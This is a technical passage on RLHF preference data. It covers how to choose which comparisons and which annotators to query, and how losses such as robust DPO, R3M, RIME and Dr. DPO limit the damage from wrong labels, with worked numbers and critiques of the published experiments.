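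Calculating a new determinant for every candidate would be slow, but a standard identity gives

$$\det\!\big(H+\beta^2p(1-p)\,zz^\top\big)=\det H\,\big[1+\beta^2p(1-p)\,z^\top H^{-1}z\big].$$

The computer only needs to find the comparison and annotator with the highest value of $\beta^2p(1-p)\,z^\top H^{-1}z$. The factor $\beta^2p(1-p)$ is the information the annotator would give about the gap between the two options, and $z^\top H^{-1}z$ is larger for features we know little about so far.

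When a trainer can choose comparisons as well as annotators, less reliable annotators lose much of their advantage. The trainer can learn the ratio between any two weights from close pairs, on which the most reliable annotators are best. If people are indifferent between one extra point of accuracy and two extra points of friendliness, accuracy must have twice the weight. The trainer cannot learn the overall scale from close pairs, because people would still be indifferent if both weights were doubled. But the trainer can compensate for a wrong scale by adjusting $\tau$, as explained earlier. Less reliable annotators are therefore most useful when the trainer cannot choose the comparisons, as in Barnett and colleagues' method.

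### Methods that choose only the comparison

Most earlier methods choose which pair to label but not who labels it. Disagreement sampling trains several reward models and selects pairs on which their predictions differ, as Christiano and colleagues did for robot clips. Volume removal selects the query whose answer should rule out the most candidate reward functions. Barnett and colleagues warn against using volume removal to choose annotators, because answers from annotators with a higher $\beta$ always rule out more candidates, even when they don't make the estimate more accurate.

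Mukherjee et al. and Scheid et al. use D-optimal design with a linear approximation that drops the factor $p(1-p)$. This removes the need for an estimate of the reward, but the method can't distinguish close pairs from lopsided ones. For an annotator with $\beta=1$, a label on a pair whose rewards differ by 5 carries 38 times less information about the reward gap than a label on a pair with equal rewards, yet the approximation treats both pairs alike if their feature differences are the same size.

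### Dual active learning, step by step

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the paper that fitted a reliability to each annotator and topic, uses the full formula to choose the comparison and the annotator together. Liu and colleagues start with a small, varied set of labelled comparisons and temporarily add a small constant to the diagonal of $H$, so that its determinant isn't zero. They then repeat four steps until the budget runs out:

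1. **Evaluate.** For every available comparison and annotator, calculate the determinant that $H$ would have with that label added, using the current reward estimate and the annotator's reliability on that topic.
2. **Select.** Choose the comparison and annotator with the largest determinant, breaking ties at random.
3. **Query.** Ask the chosen annotator which of the two responses is better.
4. **Update.** Refit the reward to all the labels collected so far.

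For instance, suppose $H$ still has 8 units for accuracy and 2 for friendliness, and the current estimated gap is 1 on an accuracy pair and 0.2 on a friendliness pair. Each pair differs by one point on its feature. On the accuracy pair, the annotator with $\beta=3$ has the highest score, $0.41/8=0.05$. On the friendliness pair, the annotator with $\beta=5$ scores $4.92/2=2.46$, so the algorithm sends the friendliness pair to that annotator.

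Refitting after every label is slow, so Liu and colleagues also have a batch version that takes the $K$ highest-scoring combinations at once. In their simulation, a run with 1,000 labels took 1,001 seconds with one label per step and 28 seconds with batches of 50. But scores don't change within a batch, so it can fill up with similar comparisons. Suppose we start with 8 units of information about accuracy and 2 about friendliness, and each of the next 50 labels adds one unit about either. A batch of 50 would all be friendliness pairs, for a determinant of $8\times52=416$, whereas 22 accuracy pairs and 28 friendliness pairs would give $30\times30=900$. The measured estimation error rose only slightly, from 1.25 with single labels to 1.29 with batches of 50 and 1.35 with batches of 100.

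After collecting the labels, Liu and colleagues choose a policy cautiously. They maximize a lower bound on its reward,

$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta^\top\bar\phi_\pi-\gamma\sqrt{\bar\phi_\pi^\top \bar H^{-1}\bar\phi_\pi},$$

where $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the responses the policy picks, $\bar H$ is the information matrix divided by the number of labels, and $\gamma$ sets the degree of caution. A response with an estimated reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.5 loses to one with an estimated reward of 1.5 and a penalty of 0.3. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap between this policy and the best one shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about four times as many.

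They show why caution can matter with an example of four actions, where the training data never include the best one. As labels accumulate, a policy that maximizes the estimated reward keeps falling short by the same amount, while the cautious policy improves. However, the best action also has the shortest feature vector, 0.1 compared with 0.22 or more for the others, which tends to give it a small penalty. Adding the same vector to every action's features would leave all comparisons unchanged but could change which action the cautious policy picks.

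### How large the gain is

In the main simulation, Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 labels on comparisons chosen from 10,000 candidates, using 20 annotators whose reliability on each of five topics was between 0 and 2. On PRISM, with the 14 groups and 22 topics described earlier, they collected 5,000 labels, then had each reward model select the best of the two to four responses to each prompt. The PRISM columns below show the average score, out of 100, that participants had given the selected responses. APO, or Active Preference Optimization, is an uncertainty-based method by Das and colleagues that chooses comparisons but not annotators.

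| What the method chooses | Simulation: estimation error | PRISM: batches of 50 | PRISM: batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Comparisons only, full formula | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Comparisons only, linear approximation | 1.84 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Comparisons only, APO | 1.99 | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| Annotators only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

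Dual active learning did much better than random choice in the simulation, but its error of 1.25 is still poor. The five true weights are all 0.5 or −0.5, so estimating every weight as zero would give an error of only 1.12. Liu and colleagues call their measure the mean squared error but define it as an unsquared distance. If the figures are squared, the all-zero estimate has an error of 1.25, the same as dual active learning. Distance is an imperfect measure, because doubling every true weight would also give an error of 1.12 but would rank all responses correctly. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared the resulting policies, and dual active learning again did best. In a second simulation with a nonlinear reward, its error was 0.61, compared with 1.57 for random choice.

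On PRISM, the gain over random choice is about 1 point out of 100 with batches of 50 and half a point with batches of 100. Liu and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant. But the score for random choice changed by 0.6 points between the two experiments, even though batch size should not affect it. Using the full formula to choose only the comparisons did worse than random choice in both experiments, although it accounted for most of the improvement in the simulation. Without the scores of the best and the average available response, it is hard to tell how much of the possible improvement one point represents. The test also had the reward model pick from existing responses by estimated reward alone, so it didn't involve the cautious policy or train a language model.

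The reward models differed more on RewardBench, a set of pairs with a designated better response. With batches of 50, the model trained with dual active learning picked the better response in 90.6% of pairs in an easy set of general questions, compared with 79.0% for the model trained with random choice. On code in six programming languages, it led by 1.6 to 5.4 percentage points, but its accuracy was only 56% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

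It is also unclear whether people supplied the training labels in the PRISM experiment. Liu and colleagues write that the labels follow the fitted preference model, which could mean that they generated the labels from that model. But they use the same sentence for an experiment in which language models supplied the labels, and the appendix doesn't settle the question. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so a prompt usually has human labels from only one group. Either the experiment generated labels for the other groups, or the algorithm could choose only the group that had answered. If the labels came from the fitted model, they matched the method's assumptions exactly, which would make training easier than with human labels.

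The budget of 5,000 also excludes the data needed to learn whom to ask. Liu and colleagues estimated the reliability of the 14 groups from preference data beforehand and held it fixed. Their robustness test only raised the reliability values, which can waste labels on people who guess but cannot make an expert look useless. If an expert's reliability is 2 but is estimated as zero, the expert scores zero on every comparison, so the algorithm never asks them and never collects the labels that would reveal the error.

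In the experiment with language models as annotators, three models could answer any comparison the algorithm chose, and dual active learning again predicted preferences best. However, Liu and colleagues required each model's reliability to add up to 10 across five topics, so every model had the same average reliability and the algorithm could not learn that one was better overall.

### Asking the most reliable person

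A simpler rule is to ask whoever is most reliable on the subject. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) tested this rule in *The Expertise Problem* on two simulated control tasks with four artificial annotators, each an expert on a different region of the robot's behaviour. On a walking task, the robot scored 890 on average when the most reliable annotator answered each query, compared with 259 when a random one did. On a balancing task, the scores were 756 and 396, but they varied so much over only five runs that the difference could be due to chance.

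The choice of comparisons can also affect reliability, because when two clips come from different regions, there may be no annotator who is expert on both. Daniels-Koch and Freedman therefore tried selecting pairs of similar clips, which raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because the model learns little from very similar clips. Combining similarity with disagreement sampling gave scores of 939 for walking and 794 for balancing. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Gaps in expertise may matter less for language models, since both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt.

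The algorithm had access to each artificial annotator's exact reliability on each query. Daniels-Koch and Freedman say this would not be feasible with real people and suggest estimating expertise from how much someone's answers vary on similar queries. A person with unusual but consistent preferences would look reliable by that measure, as would someone with a consistent bias.

### When an answer is worth its price

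The methods so far assume a fixed budget and the same price for every label. Freedman and colleagues also consider when to stop asking. In their *hidden utility bandit*, a system either acts or asks an annotator at each step. If it acts, it earns a reward it cannot see and observes only what kind of item it got. If it asks, it pays that annotator's price and learns which of two randomly drawn items they prefer. All annotators share one set of values, but each has their own $\beta$ and price. The goal is to earn as much as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less.

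Their method, active teacher selection, tracks the probability of each possible set of values and each possible mix of items. Before each step, it simulates many possible futures and chooses the action with the highest expected total. It can therefore pay for an answer that brings no immediate gain but improves many later choices. Barnett and colleagues' method looks only one answer ahead and doesn't include prices.

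In the conference example, recommending a conference is an action, and the annotators are three professors with $\beta$ values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Over 20 versions of the problem, active teacher selection earned more than strategies that explored for a fixed period and then stopped learning. But those strategies relied on the professor with $\beta=0.01$, who picks the more relevant of two paper types only 51% of the time even when their values differ by 3. Letting the planner choose the professor also beat asking one at random, but random selection is easy to beat when two of the three professors are guessing or nearly guessing. Freedman and colleagues did not test a planner that always asks the most reliable professor.

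They suggest that the nearly random professor can sometimes be the more informative one, because the share of mistakes indicates how far apart two values are. But with $\beta=0.01$, the professor would prefer application papers to benchmark papers 50.75% of the time if they were worth 8 and 5 respectively, and 50.25% of the time if they were worth 6 and 5. Telling these percentages apart would take about 40,000 answers, and each run had only 1,000 steps.

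The COVID-19 case study shows how prices can change which test is the better choice. Freedman and colleagues price a symptom survey at \$1.20, an antigen test at \$42 and a PCR test at \$62. With their reliability values and a gap of 1, a PCR test provides 14 times as much information as a survey but costs 52 times as much, so the survey provides nearly four times as much information per dollar. When the gap is near zero, the two provide about the same amount per dollar. These figures depend on the reliability values, which are open to the doubts noted earlier. They also don't account for the time that testing takes. Any test uses a step in which the system could have vaccinated someone, which favours the more accurate test.

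In the simulated vaccine trial, active teacher selection identified the best vaccine with few expensive tests. A strategy that picked vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more during the trial but learned nothing about which vaccine worked. When Freedman and colleagues raised the price of asking the professors in the conference problem, their method asked fewer questions and took longer to find the best conference.

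The planner works with small tables of possible values. Applying it to a language model would require approximating the probabilities of many possible reward models, which Freedman and colleagues leave to future work. The tests in this section used simulated annotators, language models or existing data. Live annotators may be unavailable when the algorithm picks them, get tired or improve with practice. Liu and colleagues assume that reliability stays fixed and suggest updating it during labelling as a next step.

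### When annotators do not share one reward

If everyone shares one reward and the preference model is correct, the choice of queries affects only how precisely the trainer learns that reward. If annotators want different things, the choice also affects which reward the trainer learns. In the previous section's example, 60% of annotators prefer A by 3 and 40% prefer B by 6. If the trainer picks annotators at random, A wins 57% of the labels and the standard fit favours A by 0.29. If an algorithm instead asked equal numbers from both groups, A would win only 48% and the fit would favour B by 0.09.

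Joint estimation of reliability can cause the algorithm never to ask the minority for labels. A shared-reward model gives the 40% a $\beta$ of zero, so their labels appear to carry no information. A trainer who gives existing labels too little weight can correct this later, but can't recover labels that the algorithm never requested. PRISM concentrates on controversial topics, so the reliability values that Liu and colleagues estimated for its 14 groups may partly measure how closely each group agrees with the others.

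Other things being equal, methods that choose comparisons but not annotators will request more labels for pairs that divide people. A shared-reward model treats a 57–43 split as a near tie, where each label provides 0.245 units of information, compared with 0.045 for a pair on which everyone prefers A by 3. The extra labels refine the estimate of a reward gap that doesn't describe any individual annotator. Active selection also changes how often each response appears in the comparisons, and Shirali and colleagues showed that this alone can change which response DPO ranks first.

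A trainer can correct for uneven sampling by weighting the labels. If half the labels came from the 40%, weighting theirs by 0.8 and everyone else's by 1.2 restores the 60/40 balance. This works only if every group has some chance of being asked, and the D-optimal rule doesn't ensure that because it always picks whatever scores highest. Reserving part of the budget for randomly chosen people and comparisons would provide that chance, and would show whether the people the algorithm avoids are really guessing. Freedman and colleagues suggest putting fairness constraints on who gets asked and checking the reliability estimates for demographic bias.

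If the trainer knows each annotator's type and fits a separate reward for each type, D-optimal design no longer excludes the minority. With two types, the overall determinant is the product of the determinants for each type. If both types' labels are about equally informative, this product is largest when each type provides half the labels, whatever its share of the population. The trainer would then learn both rewards about equally well, but would still have to decide how to combine them.

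## Training on data that contain wrong labels

Many preference datasets hold a single label for each comparison and no record of who gave it. A trainer who inherits such a dataset can't estimate anyone's reliability, ask the same person again or choose better questions. The remaining option is to change the loss so that wrong labels do less damage.

The methods below differ mainly in how strongly each label affects the reward gap during training. Let $g$ be the model's current gap on a pair, meaning the score of the labelled winner minus the score of the other response. DPO and the standard reward-model loss both use $\ell(g)=-\log\sigma(g)$, whose gradient with respect to $g$ has magnitude $\sigma(-g)$. As noted earlier, labels that contradict the model's scores therefore have the strongest effect.

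### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, whatever the pair, and that $\varepsilon$ is below one half. They look for a loss $f$ that equals the clean loss on average over the random flips. If the correct label has a gap of $g$, it costs $f(g)$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and its flipped version costs $f(-g)$ with probability $\varepsilon$. The same must hold when the model has the pair the wrong way round, which gives two conditions:

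$$(1-\varepsilon)f(g)+\varepsilon f(-g)=\ell(g),\qquad (1-\varepsilon)f(-g)+\varepsilon f(g)=\ell(-g).$$

Multiplying the first by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, removes $f(-g)$ and leaves

$$f(g)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose $\varepsilon=0.2$ and the model scores the better response 1 higher than the other. The ordinary loss is 0.313 for a correct label and 1.313 for a flipped one. The corrected loss is $(0.8\times0.313-0.2\times1.313)/0.6=-0.02$ for the correct label and 1.65 for the flipped one. Its average over flips is $0.8\times(-0.02)+0.2\times1.65=0.313$, the same as the ordinary loss on clean data.

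The negative value points to a weakness. Since $\ell(-g)=\ell(g)+g$, the corrected loss simplifies to

$$f(g)=\ell(g)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,g.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the last term is $-g/3$, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from about −3.3 at a gap of 10 to about −33 at a gap of 100. The pull is $\sigma(-g)+1/3$, which never drops below a third. A flipped label therefore pulls harder in the wrong direction than it would under DPO, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. They rely on the correct labels to outweigh the flipped ones, since correct labels also pull harder and are more numerous.

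That works only if correct and flipped labels act on the same gap. When a share $q$ of the labels on a pair favours A, the correction replaces $q$ with $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. For the earlier split of 73 to 27 with one label in ten wrong, the corrected share is 79%, which gives the gap of 1.3 listed there. But if $q$ exceeds $1-\varepsilon$, the corrected share exceeds 100%, and no finite gap can match it. With one label per pair, $q$ is always 0 or 1, so the gaps stay finite only if the model has to generalize across pairs or training stops early. A large model that makes many passes over the data can fit each pair separately and will widen every gap indefinitely, including those for pairs with wrong labels.

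The trainer also has to know $\varepsilon$. In the table, the true gap is 2 and 10% of labels are wrong, so A wins 80% of the labels. The second row shows label smoothing, the simpler method that the RE-PO paper used as a baseline. It adds $\varepsilon\,\ell(-g)$ where robust DPO subtracts it.

| Flip rate the trainer assumes | 0 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from robust DPO | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 | no limit |
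| Gap from label smoothing | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Randomly flipped labels shrink the learned reward gaps between responses. Label smoothing shrinks them further, so its estimates are biased, but it keeps the gaps from growing without limit. Robust DPO corrects the shrinkage if the assumed flip rate is right, but makes the gaps much too large if that rate is too high.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and testing each on held-out data. The corrected loss is unsuitable for comparing these values, because a larger $\varepsilon$ can lower it even when the predictions are the same. Accuracy is safer because, at least with enough data, random flips in the held-out labels lower every model's measured accuracy predictably and preserve the models' ranking.

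A third option, used by Crowd-BT and RE-PO, is to include the flips in the likelihood and minimize $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(g)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-g)]$. With unlimited data and the right $\varepsilon$, this loss has its minimum at the true gap, which matters more than its average value. Chowdhury and colleagues reject it as biased because its average differs from the clean loss, and they did not include it in their experiments. The loss also never goes below zero, and when the model contradicts a label by 5, its gradient has a magnitude of 0.02, compared with 1.33 for robust DPO. However, the loss is no longer convex, so training from a poor start can give almost no weight to the labels that would correct the model.

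Their main theoretical result is that label noise multiplies the estimation error by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is consistent with the earlier estimate of how many extra labels noise requires. The result assumes that the policy is linear in known features before normalization and that the reference policy's responses cover those features well. For neural networks, their bound contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data.

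In an experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, GPT-2-large continued film reviews from their first 20 tokens, and a sentiment classifier picked the more positive of two continuations. They kept only pairs with a clear difference and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for label smoothing. DPO on unflipped labels also reached 0.99. Using robust DPO's correction to train a separate reward model raised the final reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

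This test suits the method unusually well. Every pair had the same chance of a flip, which matches the assumption behind the loss, and the classifier scored only sentiment, so the policy was not penalised for excessive praise. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, found smaller gains on HH, a dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons of chatbot dialogues from the AI company Anthropic. With 40% of the training labels flipped, robust DPO correctly predicted 57.1% of the test labels and DPO 55.2%. Without added flips, robust DPO predicted slightly more labels than DPO, but GPT-4 judged its answers better than the dataset's chosen ones 52% of the time, compared with 54% for DPO's.

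If the gaps keep growing during training while held-out accuracy stalls or falls, the assumed flip rate is too high or the model has begun to fit individual pairs.

### Capping the pull of each pair

R3M needs no flip rate. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each pair its own perturbation $\delta$ and let the label follow $\sigma(g+\delta)$. A positive $\delta$ explains a surprising label without changing the reward. They assume that most pairs have no perturbation, and so charge a price $\lambda$ for each unit of it:

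$$-\log\sigma(g+\delta)+\lambda|\delta|.$$

With the reward held fixed, the best $\delta$ has a simple formula. Raising $\delta$ reduces the first term at the rate $\sigma(-(g+\delta))$ and increases the second at the rate $\lambda$. The two rates are equal when $g+\delta=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. If $g$ is already above that value, a perturbation costs more than it saves. Hence

$$\delta=\max\Big\{\log\tfrac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}-g,\;0\Big\}.$$

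Suppose $\lambda=0.75$, which puts the threshold at $\log(1/3)=-1.1$, and the model favours the other response by 3. The perturbation is then $-1.1+3=1.9$. The label's pull on the reward, $\sigma(-(g+\delta))$, is 0.75, compared with 0.95 under DPO. In general, the pull is the smaller of $\sigma(-g)$ and $\lambda$, so R3M caps the influence of a wrong label but does not remove it. The Huber loss similarly caps the influence of large errors in ordinary regression.

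Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can learn the reward almost as accurately as if the data were clean. If $s$ of the $n$ labels are corrupted and there are $d$ rewards to estimate, the squared error is at most of order $(s+d)/n$. For fixed $d$, this bound approaches zero as $n$ grows, provided $s$ grows more slowly than $n$. If a fixed 10% of labels are wrong, however, $s/n$ stays at 0.1 and the bound does not approach zero, however much data the trainer collects.

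The theorem may not say anything about R3M in particular. It sets $\lambda=1/n$, in an objective that averages the label losses over all pairs but adds up the penalties. Each pair then contributes

$$\frac1n\big[-\log\sigma(g+\delta)+|\delta|\big].$$

Raising $\delta$ above zero reduces the negative log-likelihood at the rate $\sigma(-g)$, which is always below 1, and increases the penalty at the rate 1. The best perturbation is therefore zero on every pair, and the procedure reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood. The bound can still be correct, but it then applies to the standard fit under the theorem's limits on the rewards, so it gives no reason to expect R3M to do better. R3M also identifies no outliers in this case, because every estimated perturbation is zero.

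The evidence for R3M has to come from experiments, which used a $\lambda$ much larger than $1/n$ and well below 1 on the per-pair scale. Bukharin and colleagues first trained three simulated robots with artificial annotators and scored each policy as a fraction of the score achieved by training on the true reward. The annotators chose more randomly on close pairs, gave too much weight to the end of a clip, or reversed the clearest comparisons. R3M beat the standard loss in 26 of 27 settings. With the highest level of random choice, for example, R3M raised the score from 0.79 to 0.89 for one robot and from 0.53 to 0.66 for another.

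Part of this lead may come from tuning. Bukharin and colleagues selected the best-performing settings for each method, and for R3M they could also choose among nine values of $\lambda$. The selected value was below 0.5 in 15 of the 27 cases. At such values the threshold is positive, so R3M perturbs every pair at the start of training, when all gaps are near zero. The method assumes a few outliers among many good labels, but in those runs it probably helped by changing the shape of the loss for all pairs.

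R3M also failed when the artificial annotator got the clearest comparisons wrong, reversing the quarter with the largest true differences. The three robots scored 0.21, 0.26 and 0.16 with R3M and 0.09, 0.21 and 0.08 without it. Each robot scored higher with R3M, but none learned its task well.

For language, Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on two sets of human comparisons without adding errors. Claude 3 Sonnet, another language model, then compared the model's answers from before and after preference training, using 800 prompts per task. An answer counted as a win only if Claude chose it in both orders of presentation.

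| Method | Dialogue: wins | Dialogue: losses | Summaries: wins | Summaries: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 11.2% | 57.7% | 9.0% |
| R3M with DPO | 64.1% | 11.5% | 62.1% | 11.1% |

The loss rates can be calculated from the paper's second score, which is wins minus losses. R3M won about 4 points more often on both tasks, but it did not lose less often, so its extra wins replaced ties. With 800 prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.7 points. The difference between two win rates has an error of about 2.4 points, assuming they are independent, so a 4-point lead is only suggestive. The lead in wins minus losses is well within the range of chance.

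Bukharin and colleagues also report that 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs had a positive perturbation, and conclude that both datasets contain wrong labels. Claude 3 did agree with these labels less often than with the rest, but the percentages are not error rates. With $\lambda=0.75$, R3M flags any label to which the reward model gives a probability below 25%. If one response's reward is higher by 2, careful annotators following the Bradley–Terry model still choose the other response 12% of the time, and an accurate reward model would flag all those labels. The count also rises when $\lambda$ falls or when training widens the gaps between rewards. A high or rising count, or a cluster of flagged pairs on one topic, is a warning that the assumption that outliers are few has failed.

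### Dropping or reversing suspect pairs

Filters go further than a cap and remove the label's influence altogether. In RIME, the robot-control method mentioned earlier, Cheng and colleagues derive the cut-off from the model's performance on labels it trusts. If the loss on every correct label is at most $m$, the model gives each of them a probability of at least $e^{-m}$. A flipped label then has a probability of at most $1-e^{-m}$, so its loss is at least

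$$-\log(1-e^{-m})\approx-\log m+\frac m2.$$

If $m=0.2$, the model gives correct labels a probability of at least 82% and wrong labels at most 18%, which is a loss of at least 1.71. A robot's behaviour changes during training, so correct labels on unfamiliar clips can also have high losses. RIME therefore adds a margin to the 1.71 cutoff. The margin starts at three standard deviations of the losses and shrinks to one. If the standard deviation is 0.5, RIME first drops labels with a probability below 4%, and later those below 11%. It reverses any label with a probability below 0.1%.

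The argument holds only if the model is nearly certain about every correct label. On a close pair, where the model gives each response 50%, a correct label and a flipped one both have a loss of 0.69, so no cut-off can separate them. Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six simulated tasks and report clear gains over four earlier methods. Their labels came from a program that preferred the clip with the higher total reward, except for random flips. Human annotators, unlike this program, also sincerely disagree, and a filter can't separate sincere disagreement from error.

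Suppose the 100 labels that split 73 to 27 because the true gap is 1 contain no errors, and the trainer drops the 20 that fit the model worst. All 20 come from the minority, so the remaining labels split 73 to 7 and the fitted gap rises to 2.3. Dropping all 27 minority labels would leave nothing to limit the gap. Each round makes the data look cleaner, and the model grows more confident only because labels that disagreed with it were removed.

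Filters also need a reasonable model before they can start. A policy in DPO training begins as a copy of the reference policy, so every implied reward gap is zero and every label looks equally plausible. The trainer must therefore first learn from unfiltered data. RIME partly avoids this problem for robots. The robot explores before any labels arrive, and the reward model learns to predict how novel each situation is. Cheng and colleagues found this warm start crucial, though novelty is only loosely related to what an annotator would prefer.

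ROPO, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies filtering to language models. It gives each pair a weight, fixes the sum of the weights at the number of pairs the trainer wants to keep, and alternates between updating the weights and the policy. Its loss also reduces the influence of pairs on which the policy is uncertain, which is meant to make wrong labels easier to distinguish from correct ones. Trainers using ROPO have to choose how much data to keep, much as users of robust DPO have to choose a flip rate. If they discard 20% of the pairs when only 10% have wrong labels, at least half of the discarded labels are correct. Trainers face the same choice with trimmed likelihood, a related method for data that has been deliberately corrupted.

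Bukharin and colleagues included a simple filter in their Llama-2 tests. They trained a model with DPO, dropped the pairs whose labels it supported too weakly, and trained a second model on the rest. Its win rate on summaries was 62.6%, the highest of all the methods, but on dialogue it was 55.1%, below ordinary DPO. This fits their estimate that the summary data contain more outliers, although the sampling errors are large enough that the differences could be due to chance. Training twice also doubled the computation.

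A direct way to check a filter is to have people relabel a sample of the dropped pairs without seeing the original labels. If most of them choose the same response as the first annotator, the filter is discarding preferences rather than mistakes. This check could have settled whether RIME discarded ambiguous pairs in Yuan and colleagues' robot tests.

### Preparing for the worst nearby data

Distributionally robust optimization starts from a different worry, that the training data differ from the data the model will meet. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the dataset. The robust version considers every reweighting of the dataset within some distance $\rho$ and minimizes the highest average loss among them:

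$$\min_r\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(g)\big],$$

where $P$ is the training distribution and $D$ measures how far $Q$ lies from it.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies this to reward models and to DPO. For each batch, the algorithm finds the permitted weights that give the highest loss and takes a training step with them. It measures distance by total variation, the share of weight that has to move. If a batch contains nine pairs with a loss of 0.1 and one with a loss of 3, then with $\rho=0.1$ the algorithm moves a tenth of the total weight to the high-loss pair, raising its share from 10% to 20%.

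If that pair is a rare but correctly labelled kind of question, the extra weight is useful. Mandal and colleagues, who intended the method for such cases, trained on one collection of comparisons and tested on two others. They report better average results, with the largest gains on reasoning. But if the loss is high because the label is wrong, the method doubles the weight of an error. It assumes that the labels are right and the mix of prompts is wrong. A trainer can check this by having people relabel some of the pairs that gain weight.

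Dr. DPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, has a similar name and the opposite effect. Its loss is

$$-T\log\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma(g_i)^{1/T}\Big],$$

where $T$ is a setting they write as $\beta'$. Each pair's weight is proportional to $\sigma(g_i)^{1/T}$, so labels that the model finds implausible lose weight. Wu and colleagues describe this as preparing for the worst case, but their formula looks for the nearby distribution on which the labels have the highest likelihood, which is the best case for the model. In their own example, a correct label has a loss of 0.1 and a flipped one a loss of 1.0. With $T=0.1$, the weights are 2 and nearly 0. At the default of $T=1$, they are 1.42 and 0.58, whereas a worst-case version of the same formula would give 0.58 and 1.42.

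The inequality in the guarantee stated for Dr. DPO also seems to be reversed. Under that guarantee, with enough data, the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the ordinary loss under any nearby distribution, including the training distribution itself. But if the two labels in the example stand for two equally common kinds of data, the ordinary loss is 0.55, while the Dr. DPO loss at $T=0.1$ is 0.17.

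Giving implausible labels less weight is still a reasonable way to handle random errors. The table shows how strongly each method widens the gap within each of three pairs, treated as one batch. A negative value means that training narrows the gap.

| Method | Model favours labelled winner by 3 | Model is indifferent | Model favours the other response by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
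| Label smoothing, ε = 0.2 | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
| Likelihood with flips, ε = 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| R3M, λ = 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Filter that drops labels below 10% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Dr. DPO, T = 1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Worst case, ρ = 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

The last column matters most. A small value there keeps a wrong label from misleading the model when the model is right about the third pair, but it also stops a correct label from fixing the model's mistake. Methods with a small last value therefore depend on a good starting model, as RE-PO does. One sign of failure is that accuracy never improves on the pairs the starting model got wrong.

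Another side effect of Dr. DPO, at its default setting of $T=1$, is that the model learns which response the majority prefers but not how large the majority is. The loss is minus the logarithm of the average probability that the model gives to the labels. For 100 labels that split 73 to 27, that average is $0.73\,\sigma(g)+0.27\,\sigma(-g)$, which keeps rising as the gap $g$ grows, so the gap has no limit. With $T=2$ the gap would settle at 2, and only a very large $T$ brings it back to the Bradley–Terry value of 1. Trainers usually compute such averages within small batches, which weakens the effect. With one pair per batch, Dr. DPO is identical to DPO, so batch size becomes a second setting to tune.

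Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on HH with a model of 2.8 billion parameters. Without added flips, it predicted 66.2% of the test labels, compared with 63.6% for DPO; with 40% of the training labels flipped, the figures were 58.8% and 55.2%. Wu and colleagues take the gain without added flips as evidence that the original data contain wrong labels, but the change in the loss might have produced a gain even on clean data.

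GPT-4 preferred Dr. DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 56.7% of the time after training without added label flips, and 61.7% of the time after training with 40% of the labels flipped. Flipping labels should not improve a model, so the increase suggests that these win rates vary by several points for reasons unrelated to the labels. This also casts doubt on smaller differences between methods in the same comparison.

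*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) returns to a true worst case but restricts it to the labels. Its method, DPO-PRO, takes the prompts and responses as given and requires an estimate $q$ of the share of people who prefer the first response. It moves that share by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ in whichever direction increases the loss. If $q=0.7$, $\rho=0.1$ and the model favours the first response, the training target drops from 70% to 55.5%, and the gap settles at 0.22 instead of 0.85. With the same $\rho$, the model learns no preference when $q$ is between 35% and 65%.

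DPO-PRO thus makes the model cautious where opinion is divided. It has no effect when a pair has only one yes-or-no label, because $q$ is then 0 or 1 and the method does not let it move. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing these values with about 0.05 and 0.95, but then $q$ can move by the same amount for every pair, and the trainer is again guessing an error rate. The method is best suited to data where several people label each pair or an AI judge supplies probabilities. If those probabilities are confidently wrong, DPO-PRO offers little protection.

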